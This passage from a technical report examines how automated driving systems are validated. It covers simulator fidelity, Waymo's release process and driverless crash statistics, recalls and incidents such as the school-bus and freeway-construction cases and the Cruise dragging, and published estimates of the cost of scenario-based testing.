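A simulator is valid only for a particular use. A simulator used to find failures needs to be right fairly often. The five in eight that Fremont and colleagues achieved is ample, because unsafe cases made up only 2% of the simulated space and would have been hard to find on the track by chance. A simulator used to compare two software versions can make errors as long as they affect both versions in the same way. For a pass/fail verdict, the share of false passes matters most, and a risk estimate also requires knowing how often vehicles encounter each scenario.

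The survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues recommends stating the decision, the system, the class of scenarios and the acceptance criteria beforehand, then running the same software in matched simulated and physical tests. Researchers should report all four combinations of pass and fail across the simulated and physical tests, and separate routine scenarios from those close to the limit. UN guidance also includes comparisons between virtual and physical tests.

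Many validation studies compare measurement curves from simulation and reality rather than pass/fail verdicts. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) compares representative real-world scenarios with the same scenarios repeated on a platform that combines physical and virtual traffic. The measurements correlated strongly, although the platform's traffic oscillated more. But correlation shows only whether two curves rise and fall together. A simulator that always overstates the distance to other road users by a metre can correlate perfectly with reality and still pass a vehicle that misses the required distance by less than a metre.

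Agreement on some scenarios may not extend to others. Simulated and real results for the small car agreed completely on the easy course for both driving systems, so a team that had validated the simulator only there would have missed the problem at the bend. The error can also depend on a factor that nobody thought to vary, such as the direction of a turn. The simulated car's turning radius was wrong by 0.16 metres to the right but by 0.81 metres to the left, probably because its developers had calibrated it on right turns.

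Simulated tests that use the same model also share its errors. If the spray model is wrong, it is wrong in all 10,000 scenarios with spray, and repeating them only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Track tests may not reveal the error because, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), engineers cannot reproduce weather on demand at a proving ground. Zhao and colleagues give an example of formal reasoning about how well synthetic and real results align, but they describe it as a first step.

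Even a careful comparison of simulated and track results can become outdated, because retraining the driving network, replacing a camera or updating the simulator can change which differences matter. For each new version, the manufacturer has to decide which track tests to repeat. The survey proposes experiments that compare repeating a selection of tests with repeating all of them, and count the changed verdicts that the selection misses.

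## What deployed fleets show about testing before release

Once a version carries passengers without a safety driver, its road record becomes a check on the earlier tests. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, is the best case to study because it has described how it approves releases and publishes both its driverless mileage and its crashes. Its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo also filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, for behaviour such as driving past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes.

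### How Waymo decides that a version is ready

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a process that Waymo repeats for software upgrades, new vehicles or hardware, and extensions of the ODD. Staff review the results of all the company's test methods in order, then apply engineering judgment to each case. If they cannot establish that a change is ready, Waymo holds it until they have resolved the critical problems. A Safety Board of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams settles the issues that need senior attention. Waymo does not release a version on a coverage figure alone because, in its experience, no single method is sufficient (*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, 2020). When it published that paper, its vehicles had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads since 2009, mostly with a trained operator in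 the driver's seat.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes the method closest to scenario coverage, collision-avoidance testing. Engineers build a set of concrete scenarios for the ODD, run the candidate software through each one in simulation, and score every run for collisions and serious injuries. They then combine the scores to see whether the candidate meets the acceptance criteria. The benchmark is NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. Real drivers are sometimes impaired or looking elsewhere, so NIEON is a stricter standard than the average driver.

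The score counts collisions and injuries, so a car that breaks a traffic rule without hitting anybody can still do well. Engineers also combine the results, so depending on how finely they group the scenarios, a candidate may meet the criteria while handling a few of them badly.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

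According to Waymo's safety page, its system has driven the equivalent of hundreds of human lifetimes on the road and in simulation. The page gives no separate total for simulated miles, but such a total would be hard to interpret because a million simulated miles on an empty road would test less of the operational design domain (ODD) than a hundred well-chosen cut-ins.

### The driverless record

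In its first million miles without a human driver, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions that drivers would normally report to the police. By the end of June 2026, its driverless mileage had reached 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published differences and percentages. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, as Waymo does for its crash rates, and treat the human rate as known.

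| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. The human benchmark is a bigger source of uncertainty because it depends on choices that the intervals don't account for. Waymo calculates it from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The choice of city also has a large effect. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below the local benchmark but would be only 66% below the Phoenix one.

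Waymo adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag and serious-injury crashes, although some of those probably go unreported too, so it may slightly understate the reduction in both. It also doesn't adjust for time of day, because it lacks the data, although crash rates are higher late at night.

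Waymo avoids a mismatch of units by counting crashed vehicles, not crashes, for both its fleet and human drivers. When two human drivers collide after 100 miles each, the statistics show one crash but two crashed vehicles in 200 miles. A robotaxi fleet counts only its own vehicle. The United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, so comparing a fleet's rate with human crashes per mile would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

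The benchmark includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles also compared the fleet with newer cars that have modern driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that bodily injury claims in that study were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for the newer cars. Nobody has made the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because no one knows how many miles people drive in that state. Waymo tests releases against the NIEON model, which represents such a driver, so the fleet's road record cannot confirm that a release beat the model.

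The record agrees in one respect with the simulated reconstructions from Chandler, in which the software did best when it replaced the driver who had caused the conflict. On the road, there were 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections against an expected 404, and 2 single-vehicle crashes against an expected 72. The reduction in rear-end crashes was smaller, with 88 against an expected 169. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, but many of the rear-end crashes were probably human drivers hitting a Waymo from behind, which its software can do little about. The single-vehicle figure also supports Qian and colleagues' decision to leave such crashes out of their test set, although none of the cities has much snow, so icy bends remain untested.

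Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, but the evidence is weaker for Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance, so Waymo having none is strong evidence of a reduction. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two, and a fleet no safer than they are would have a 15% chance of having none.

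Waymo's total mileage is now almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed to show that an ADS is no more deadly than human drivers. But their calculation assumed no deaths and a system that did not change. Waymo pools the mileage of all its software versions. It does not report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

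Waymo's fleet drives enough miles to reveal a large increase in injury crashes from a single version, but not a small one. Quartz (2026) reports a total of more than 220 million miles through March, so the fleet added about 50 million in the three months to March. At that pace, a version in service for two months would drive about 34 million miles and have around 23 injury crashes at Waymo's average rate. If the version were twice as dangerous, it would have about 46, and the company would notice. If it were 20% worse, it would have 27, which is well within ordinary variation. A manufacturer with a smaller fleet could miss even a doubling.

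### Miles with a driver on watch

Tesla instead gathers data and road experience for its driverless service from customers' cars, which use a Level 2 system that the driver has to supervise. Supervised miles accumulate quickly because customers buy the cars and do the driving, but their crash record reflects the driver and the software together. If the software alone would crash once in 100,000 miles and drivers prevented 99 of every 100 of those crashes, the record would show one crash in 10 million miles, a hundredth of the software's own rate.

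A developer that counts only actual crashes during supervised driving learns little about how its cars would drive alone, so it also has to examine the moments when the driver took over. In its 2020 road data, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the operator had not intervened, and counted the simulated contacts alongside the real ones. This makes supervised miles much more informative, although the results depend on the simulator and on how other road users would have reacted.

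There is less public evidence on Tesla's driverless cars. Companies have to report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes four further reports from Tesla, one of them classified as a collision under a remote operator. Such reports do not give a crash rate without the number of miles driven. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whom Waymo quotes on its safety page, hopes that other companies will publish crashes and mileage as Waymo does.

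When mileage is missing, researchers can compare the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024. A crash type's share can rise even when its rate falls. In Waymo's figures, rear-end crashes make up 48% of its injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected from human drivers, although their rate was almost 50% lower than the human benchmark. Their share rose because the rates of other types fell much further. Engineers can therefore use the mix to find scenarios that deserve more tests, but not to judge whether the fleet is safe.

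A Level 3 motorway system would be harder to judge from its road record than a robotaxi. The driver takes over when prompted, so the record depends partly on how well drivers respond. Serious crashes are also rarer per kilometre on motorways, and customers may use the system for only part of a trip. Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparisons because it has driven too few miles on them.

### The Cruise collision and the towed pickup

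Recall filings and investigations describe how a vehicle failed, but not which scenarios the developer had tested. Outsiders can therefore only infer whether the developer left the situation out of its tests, simulated it wrongly, or tested it and accepted the result.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath. According to an investigation by the engineering firm Exponent, summarised in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car's sensors had detected the first collision, and the car slowed slightly a fraction of a second before hitting her. She then fell out of view of its LiDAR. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on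 robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the software classified the impact as a side collision and was programmed to pull over after one. In its recall filing with NHTSA, Cruise said that this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian lying low in the car's path.

Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident, but *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car had several ways to avoid the first impact and did not recognise that somebody was about to be hit in the next lane. The software then lost track of her and failed to detect her during the dragging, even though her legs were partly visible to a camera.

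The dragging is the clearer gap in testing, and the test scenarios probably didn't include it. Collision-avoidance tests check whether the car hits somebody, so they measure little after contact. In this crash the most serious mistake came after contact, during a manoeuvre. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that engineers had designed that manoeuvre to make the car safer. A scenario list would need to cover the vehicle's possible estimates of its situation after a crash as well as the traffic before it. Even then, object simulation might have produced a false pass, because it would have given the planner the woman's true position under the car.

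Two months later, Waymo reported to the Phoenix police that its cars had collided twice with a pickup that was being towed. According to the company's explanation, reprinted in Autonomous Vehicle International, the software predicted the pickup's motion wrongly because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. Waymo began updating the fleet on 20 December 2023 and, after talks with NHTSA, recalled the earlier software in 2024.

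This is a case in which the uniformity hypothesis of Alexander and colleagues failed on a public road. An entry for "vehicle under tow" on a test list would have counted as covered after a few ordinary tows, in which the towed vehicle points roughly in its direction of travel. The angle between the two vehicles was probably either missing from the parameter list or given too narrow a range. Random testing would not have helped much, because few people would have included that angle in the simulator's traffic model either.

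### Stopped school buses

Waymo's school-bus recall covered 3,067 vehicles and concerned a fault introduced by a software update released on 20 August 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, the software already had a feature that keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicts the intentions of other road users. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The feature had not caused this before the update.

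Waymo installed the release on most of its fleet in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it, in what Waymo later identified as the first known case. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the whole fleet had a fix by 17 November. Waymo counted 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

School buses were almost certainly in the scenario set, since the software had rules for them. The tests probably either did not reproduce the combination of conditions that made the software classify the car as blocking somebody, or stopped scoring once the car had halted. A test scored on collisions would also have recorded a pass, because no child was in the way. A change to one component can invalidate earlier passes in scenarios that seem unrelated to it. If engineers had rerun only the prediction tests after the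 August change, they would have left out the stopped-bus scenario.

The fix had passed validation, but the problem continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigators, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The error was the assistant's, and a scenario simulator does not include the assistant. The software would have passed a test that ended before the prompt or supplied the right answer.

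Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board had looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally, and by that measure the cars might have seemed acceptable. Regulators have not accepted that comparison as the standard. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

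### Closed freeway lanes and flooded roads

The largest of the 2026 cases began in Phoenix in April, when a Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway roadworks. Eight days later, five more did the same in a single day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added operational safeguards. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was going on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo began installing new software on its 3,871 affected vehicles on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

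According to the next recall, there were 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In a separate incident, a car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November because its cars kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and for now the remedy is to keep them off freeways.

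Construction zones were in the test set by June at the latest, so a missing category does not explain the later incidents. The category is broad, though, and ramp signs, rows of cones and moving police cars pose different problems for perception and planning. Engineers who test a fix against the recorded failures and some variations learn mainly whether those failures will recur. Waymo has not published its freeway mileage before and after the June update, so it is unknown whether the update reduced the rate of incursions.

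The flooding behind the May 2026 recall is the best candidate for a situation that developers knew about and accepted. A car with no passengers came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, detected that it might be impassable, and drove on at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping in such cases. Developers had therefore anticipated floodwater but given the car a response that was too weak on faster roads. Testing more scenarios would have helped only if a tester had objected to the car driving on. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules so that its cars would avoid roads likely to flood.

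A child running out from behind a parked car is a standard test case, and Waymo says its cars regularly encounter pedestrians who appear this way. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars struck a child who had run from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA reported in its notice opening an investigation that it was drop-off time and that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. If the simulated scenario contained only the SUV and the child, the test may have shown that no driver could have stopped in time. But a careful driver who saw the school and the crossing guard might already have been driving more slowly.

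### Limits of fleet records

Waymo's crash table shows almost nothing about these failures. The school-bus recall and the November incidents in closed lanes involved no collisions, and the comparison leaves out freeways. A fleet can therefore have a very good injury record while repeatedly doing something a regulator considers too dangerous to continue. Both the release tests and the crash statistics miss such behavior because they count mainly collisions and injuries.

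Failures in a fleet also come in clusters because every car runs the same software. In each of three clusters, cars essentially repeated one mistake: two collisions with the same towed pickup, five incursions in a day in Phoenix, and seven in the Bay Area. The mileage formula assumes that miles are independent, so clustered failures make the usual confidence intervals too narrow. The effect on Waymo's injury figures is probably small so far, but one bad update could cause many crashes in a night.

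The operator also chooses where its cars drive. Paoletto reports that Waymo operates in 15 US cities, but the published crash comparisons cover five areas, so most of the newer cities do not yet have crash statistics of their own. Analysts cited by Quartz caution that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. Because Waymo owns every vehicle, it can also withdraw from the affected roads within hours when a weakness appears. Part of its low crash rate comes from this control over where its cars drive. A manufacturer that sells cars has less control, since customers will expect their motorway pilot to work in the places and weather for which they bought it. The manufacturer could switch the function off remotely, but it would have to explain this to people who had paid for it.

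Whether higher coverage before release leads to fewer failures afterwards remains unknown, because no company publishes a release's test coverage alongside its road record. Waymo's results could be due to good scenario coverage, cautious routes, strong sensors, remote assistance or fast repairs, and its published data are not enough to tell which. Waymo could start to study this with its August 2025 release, because it knows which behaviour changed, when it changed and how the fault appeared on the road. Its engineers could run that release and the one before it through several competing test sets to see which, if any, would have exposed the school-bus fault in time.

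## Cost and scale inside companies

Rerunning old releases through competing test sets would cost money, like any other release test, and developers seldom publish what they spend on testing. Most public cost figures come from surveys of executives and from firms that sell testing services or software.

### Estimates of the total bill

The consultancy McKinsey asked 75 executives what automated driving would cost to develop. According to its report *What's next for autonomous vehicles?*, many expected early Level 4 uses to cost between $0.6 billion and $1.5 billion, and robotaxis could cost five times as much. These sums include hardware and software development as well as validation, which covers simulation tools, data collection and storage, cloud simulation, and tests on closed sites and public roads that require hundreds of drivers.

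Other firms have used McKinsey's research to estimate the cost of validation alone. The British engineering company HORIBA MIRA did so when it launched a testing project, in *CERTUS to enable quicker, cheaper and safer vehicle automation systems* (2023). *Efficient methods to achieve test coverage* (Hillman, 2025), by one of its managers, gives different figures from a later McKinsey report. A third estimate, in Foretellix's *Navigating the AV Industry's Cost Crisis*, comes from the chief executive of a company that sells coverage-driven test software.

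| Estimate | What it covers | Amount | Share of development cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HORIBA MIRA, citing McKinsey | Verifying a Level 4 car | up to $400 million | one third |
| The same | Verifying a robotaxi | $1.6 billion | 50% |
| Hillman, citing McKinsey | Validating a Level 3 lane-keeping system | about £350 million | 27% |
| The same | Validating a robotaxi | about £2 billion | 50% |
| Foretellix | Testing for one programme, per year | $0.8–2.7 billion | "more than half" |

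The top of Foretellix's range for a single year is higher than either figure for validating a robotaxi over its whole development. Foretellix does not show how it arrived at the range, and a high figure helps it sell software. The McKinsey figures are independent of the vendors, but they are estimates, not records of spending.

Cost already influences which systems companies plan to build. In McKinsey's later survey, *Where to next?*, experts ranked high costs as the biggest problem in development. Only 39% expected the mass market for private cars to centre on Level 3 or higher by 2035, down from 52% in 2023. McKinsey suggests that development and validation costs may be one reason.

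McKinsey, HORIBA MIRA and Foretellix do not break their totals down into a price for a kilometre with a safety driver, a day on a proving ground or an hour of simulation. The best-documented unit price is for turning recorded traffic into scenarios, which engineers do before any testing.

### What a recorded scenario costs

Engineers who want to test cut-ins with realistic values need to know how people cut in. They can record real traffic, which is expensive, or let a program generate scenarios, some of which will be unrealistic. *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (Glasmacher, Schuldes and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for finding the cheapest mix of the two that reaches a required coverage.

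They treat each scenario as a point in a space of parameters, and each point covers a small ellipsoid around itself. Coverage is the combined volume of the ellipsoids, so a scenario that closely resembles an earlier one adds almost nothing. If scenarios arrive at random, the covered volume V grows with their number x roughly as

$$V(x)=a\left(1-e^{-b\,x^{c}}\right)+V_{pre}$$

Here V_pre is the volume that earlier data covers, a is the most volume that further scenarios could add, and b and c are constants fitted to the data. Dividing V(x) by a + V_pre gives the coverage.

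The worked example uses inD, a set of drone recordings of German junctions. Glasmacher and colleagues reduced each scenario to two numbers, a road user's speed on entering the junction and on leaving it. The 13,599 pairs in the data reached 81.52% of the estimated limit. The paper's expert estimates put the cost of labelling ten seconds of traffic, with road users marked ten times per second, at €90 for drone footage, €240 for roadside sensors and €740 for sensors on a vehicle.

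The table below combines the coverage curve with these prices, assuming that c is 1 and that every pair of speeds needs its own labelled scenario. The second assumption overstates the cost if several road users appear in one recording.

| Coverage of the two speeds | Pairs needed | Drone, €90 | Roadside, €240 | Vehicle, €740 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81.5% (the inD data) | 13,599 | €1.2 million | €3.3 million | €10.1 million |
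| 95% | about 24,100 | €2.2 million | €5.8 million | €17.9 million |
| 99% | about 37,100 | €3.3 million | €8.9 million | €27.4 million |

Raising coverage from 95% to 99% takes about 13,000 more pairs, nearly as many as it took to reach 81.5%. With random collection, most new recordings repeat what the catalogue already contains.

Generated scenarios are cheaper, but somebody has to check that they are valid. To show that a generator's error rate e is below the allowed rate, the team checks a random sample of size

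$$n=\frac{Z^2\,e\,(1-e)}{t^2}$$

where t is the margin between the actual and the allowed error rate, and Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Suppose 4% of the generated scenarios are invalid and the project allows 5%. The margin is one percentage point, so the team needs 1,476 checks. For a batch of 10,000 scenarios that is reasonable, but for a batch of 1,000 it means checking everything. The team can do better by first checking 250 of the 1,000 and throwing out the invalid ones, which lowers the error rate to about 3%. The margin is then two points, and 210 further random checks are enough, for a total of 460.

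Glasmacher and colleagues trained a scenario generator on different amounts of the inD data. With more recordings, it made fewer errors and reached more of the parameter space. With too few, it could not reach the required coverage however many scenarios it produced. When recordings became more expensive, the cheapest mix used more generated scenarios, so the total cost rose much more slowly than the price of a recording. The required coverage affected cost more than the allowed error rate did. They conclude that generated scenarios can replace some, but not all, of the recordings.

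The euro amounts rest on expert judgement, and the model assumes that setting up a generator costs little compared with recording. It leaves out simulation on the assumption that every method needs about the same amount. A scenario with two speeds at a junction is also far simpler than a motorway cut-in in rain. The 81.52% applies only to the kind of traffic recorded, so if the drones flew only by day, it applies only to daytime driving.

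Errors in the data can distort the curve. In a second data set of about 1.6 million trajectories, some of them faulty, the estimated limit kept rising as Glasmacher and colleagues added data. A faulty trajectory looks like a rare event that had not been recorded before, so adding faulty trajectories can raise a team's coverage figure.

### Cheaper labels with SCOUT

A developer that only wants to know which kinds of situation its recordings contain can use much simpler labels. *SCOUT* describes a tool of the same name that marks which of 68 types of traffic conflict, such as a car turning across the vehicle's path, occur in a scene of 5 to 15 seconds. Researchers at Stanford and Nuro, a developer of automated vehicles, built the tool and tried it on 90,000 scenes from Nuro's fleet.

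The researchers used 10,000 labelled scenes to adapt a vision-language model, a large network that takes images and text. That model labelled the other 80,000 scenes. They trained a much smaller network, SCOUT, to reproduce the model's labels. SCOUT does not process the camera images again because it uses internal features that the vehicle's perception software has already computed.

| Labeller | Time per scene | Time for 90,000 scenes |
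|---|---|---|
| Person | 10–15 minutes | 15,000–22,500 hours |
| Vision-language model | 69.4 seconds | 1,735 hours |
| SCOUT | 7.3 seconds | 183 hours |

The times for the full set are simple multiplications and leave out the work of training SCOUT, which included about 1,540 hours for the vision-language model to label the 80,000 scenes. Using SCOUT instead of the larger model therefore saves the developer hardly any time on the first collection, but it does save time on later ones.

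SCOUT scored nearly as high as the larger model, 0.80 against 0.84, on a scale that combines false labels and missed ones, where 1 is perfect. Both scores measure agreement with the original 10,000 labels, which came from a mostly automated annotator and not from people watching video. The study therefore gives little evidence of how often SCOUT agrees with a human expert.

Labelling errors matter most for rare situations, which a coverage report is meant to flag when they are missing. Suppose a conflict occurs in one scene in 10,000, and the labeller wrongly reports it in one scene in 1,000. Among 90,000 scenes, there would be nine real examples and about 90 false ones. If the project requires ten examples of each type, the report would show the category as full when it is one real example short. A person would have to check the rare categories, but these are a small part of the data.

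SCOUT would probably also need retraining whenever the developer retrains its perception network, because the features SCOUT reads would change. It is one of the few published accounts of coverage measurement from inside a developer, and it describes both human labelling and large models as too expensive to use on all of a fleet's data.

### Building a catalogue and sharing it

To turn labelled recordings into a test catalogue, engineers still have to decide which logical scenarios the ODD needs, set the parameter ranges, describe the roads and write pass/fail criteria. The German PEGASUS project, which started in January 2016, gives an idea of the effort. It had 17 partners at the start, including Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel, Volkswagen, Bosch and Continental. PEGASUS (2019) justified the scenario approach by the distance that road testing would otherwise require, which it put at 6.14 billion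 kilometres for a motorway system.

The PEGASUS project had a total budget of €34.5 million, and the government paid €16.3 million of it, according to *Project for the establishment of generally accepted quality criteria, tools and methods*, a summary by BASt, Germany's highway research institute. The partners used the money to develop a method and try it on a single Level 3 function for motorways. They built a traffic model and a database of test cases around that function, and TaaS News' *Daimler tests automated driving as a part of the PEGASUS project* describes both as central to the testing work.

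Much of Bosch's effort in the PEGASUS project went into models. In *PEGASUS*, Bosch's final report on its share of the project, Speh, Brade and colleagues describe radar and camera models that reproduce effects such as hidden objects and a limited field of view. They also sort the limits of the scenario approach into assumptions that may not hold, evidence without a sound basis, and evidence that nobody uses.

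Extending the method to towns took a follow-up project, VVM, which brought together 21 partners for four years and presented its results in November 2023 (Mercedes-Benz, 2023). According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, VVM's example was a city-centre junction, for which the partners first had to investigate which combinations of influences make urban traffic critical. They could reuse the general procedure from the motorway project but not the scenarios.

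Road pilots are also expensive. According to Autovista24's *L3Pilot showcases autonomous driving and automotive collaboration* (2021), car makers and research institutes spent about €68 million on L3Pilot, a European trial in which 14 partners tested automated driving on public roads between April 2019 and February 2021. That is about twice the PEGASUS budget, although the two projects had different aims and neither ended in a release decision.

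Companies can split the cost of a catalogue by sharing it. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) names three shared scenario databases, ADScene, Safety Pool and SAKURA, and *scenario.center* (2024) describes a public one that turns recorded traffic into input for simulators. According to the University of Warwick's *Projects and initiatives*, the European project SYNERGIES aims to lower testing costs, among other goals, and plans a scenario collection that its partners will keep up to date. Every manufacturer can use a shared recording of a cut-in, but each has to choose the ranges for its own ODD. The engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) had no established way of telling when a collection is large enough.

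### From an abstract scenario to a coverage report

Coverage-driven tools automate the steps between the catalogue and the safety case. For the motorway pilot, an engineer might write an abstract cut-in scenario in which another car starts in the next lane and ends up 5 to 50 metres ahead of the vehicle. The engineer also defines what to cover, such as the 100 combinations of five speed ranges, five gap ranges and four kinds of weather.

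Software then picks concrete values and a stretch of road that fit the description, and runs the tests. Monitors record what happened, because it can differ from what was planned. If the motorway pilot brakes as soon as the other car indicates, a cut-in that the tool planned at 10 metres may happen at 25, and the test belongs in a different box. The tool counts the boxes that the runs reached and generates more tests for the empty ones.

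In the last step, the tool merges results from simulation, track and road. Suppose simulated runs reached 80 of 100 boxes and road drives reached 30, including five that the simulated runs had missed. Merged coverage is then 85%. That figure is easy to misread because a box with 1,000 simulated passes of the current software counts the same as a box that one test car passed through last year with an older version. A useful report would show the source and software version for each box.

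*Using Domain Coverage to Measure an Automated Driving System's Performance* (2020), by the tool vendor Applied Intuition, describes this kind of report, which groups scenarios by the requirement they test so that engineers can see which requirements have few tests. The company proposed measuring coverage directly on the ODD but admitted that results from simulation and road drives are hard to map onto an ODD automatically. It also stated that failures of these systems are not continuous, so testing a sample proves nothing about the points in between. If that is right, it is a problem for methods such as GUARD, which predict results at untested points from nearby ones.

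Foretellix presents large-scale test generation as the solution to the industry's costs. It compares the change to chip design, where companies moved from testing physical prototypes to virtual verification with coverage measurement. The comparison is reasonable for the tools, but chip designers can specify the signals a chip will receive, while nobody can specify everything a vehicle will encounter on a road. The article quotes one person on the customer side, Ury Zhilinsky of Nuro, who calls large-scale simulation a key technology for safe deployment and cost control but gives no figures for either.

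Europe's SUNRISE project designed a similar chain for use across companies. *SUNRISE* describes three blocks. In the first, users store scenarios and retrieve those that fit the ODD. In the second, they turn these into test cases, assign each to simulation, a proving ground or the road, and run the tests. The third covers evaluation, coverage analysis and the safety case. According to the transport partnership ERTICO, the project had a budget of €13.5 million and ran from September 2022 to August 2025.

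The partners presented the finished framework in June 2025, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal. Connected Automated Driving's *SUNRISE Safety Assurance Framework Handbook* (2025) reports that a type-approval authority has demonstrated its use. But CORDIS lists adoption by manufacturers, suppliers and certifiers as a long-term goal, so SUNRISE is evidence that the chain can work in trials, but not that companies use it to release vehicles.

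### Certus and the promise of fewer tests

The UK's Certus project aimed to cut the cost of testing automated driving systems by choosing tests better. HORIBA MIRA led it from 2023 to March 2025, with the car maker Polestar, the simulation company IPG Automotive, the innovation agency Connected Places Catapult and Coventry University. At the launch, the partners' targets were a 40% cut and an average saving of £200 million per vehicle model. Those targets imply that testing costs an average of £500 million per model, well above the £350 million that Hillman later cited for a Level 3 system.

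Certus starts with a random sample of scenarios and then, much like GUARD, draws each later batch from the areas where its predictions are least certain. The test system was Apollo, connected to IPG's CarMaker simulator.

In Mobility Engineering Technology's *Sharper Testing Delivers Better AV Performance*, Aaron Mandalia of HORIBA MIRA reports that 2,500 scenarios spread across the test space gave a 56% confidence rating in the system's performance, while 550 chosen by Certus gave 77%. Mandalia puts the saving in total test time at around 40%, about half the 78% cut in scenarios, probably because preparation, analysis and the track runs that check the simulator shrink much less than the number of simulations.

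The result supports choosing tests one batch at a time, as in the GUARD experiments, but it is hard to use in a release decision. The article does not define the confidence rating, so the 77% cannot be compared with the 95% in the mileage formula. Mandalia is the company's technical sales lead for automated vehicles, and the saving matches the percentage the partners announced as their target in 2023. A comparison on Polestar's own software, with hours and costs, would give manufacturers a much better idea of what to expect.

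### What repeats with every version and variant

Foretellix counts tens of thousands of variants for each of several hundred scenario categories, or tens of millions in all, and developers would have to rerun them after every bug fix. That much computing seems expensive, and much research aims to reduce it. *SimFusion* (2026) searches for failures by combining detailed simulators with ones that need less computing. It used 44 seconds of computing per confirmed failure, excluding setup, or 62 seconds when the one-time setup was spread over six test campaigns. Reusing the setup in more campaigns reduces the computing per failure. A competing method, which trains a fast stand-in for the simulator, used 99 seconds.

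At that rate, set-up adds 108 seconds per failure if only one campaign uses it, which makes SimFusion the slower method at 152 seconds. With two campaigns the methods take about the same time, and with sixty SimFusion would need about 46 seconds per failure. The saving depends on reusing the set-up, so it would be smaller if engineers had to redo that work for each new software version.

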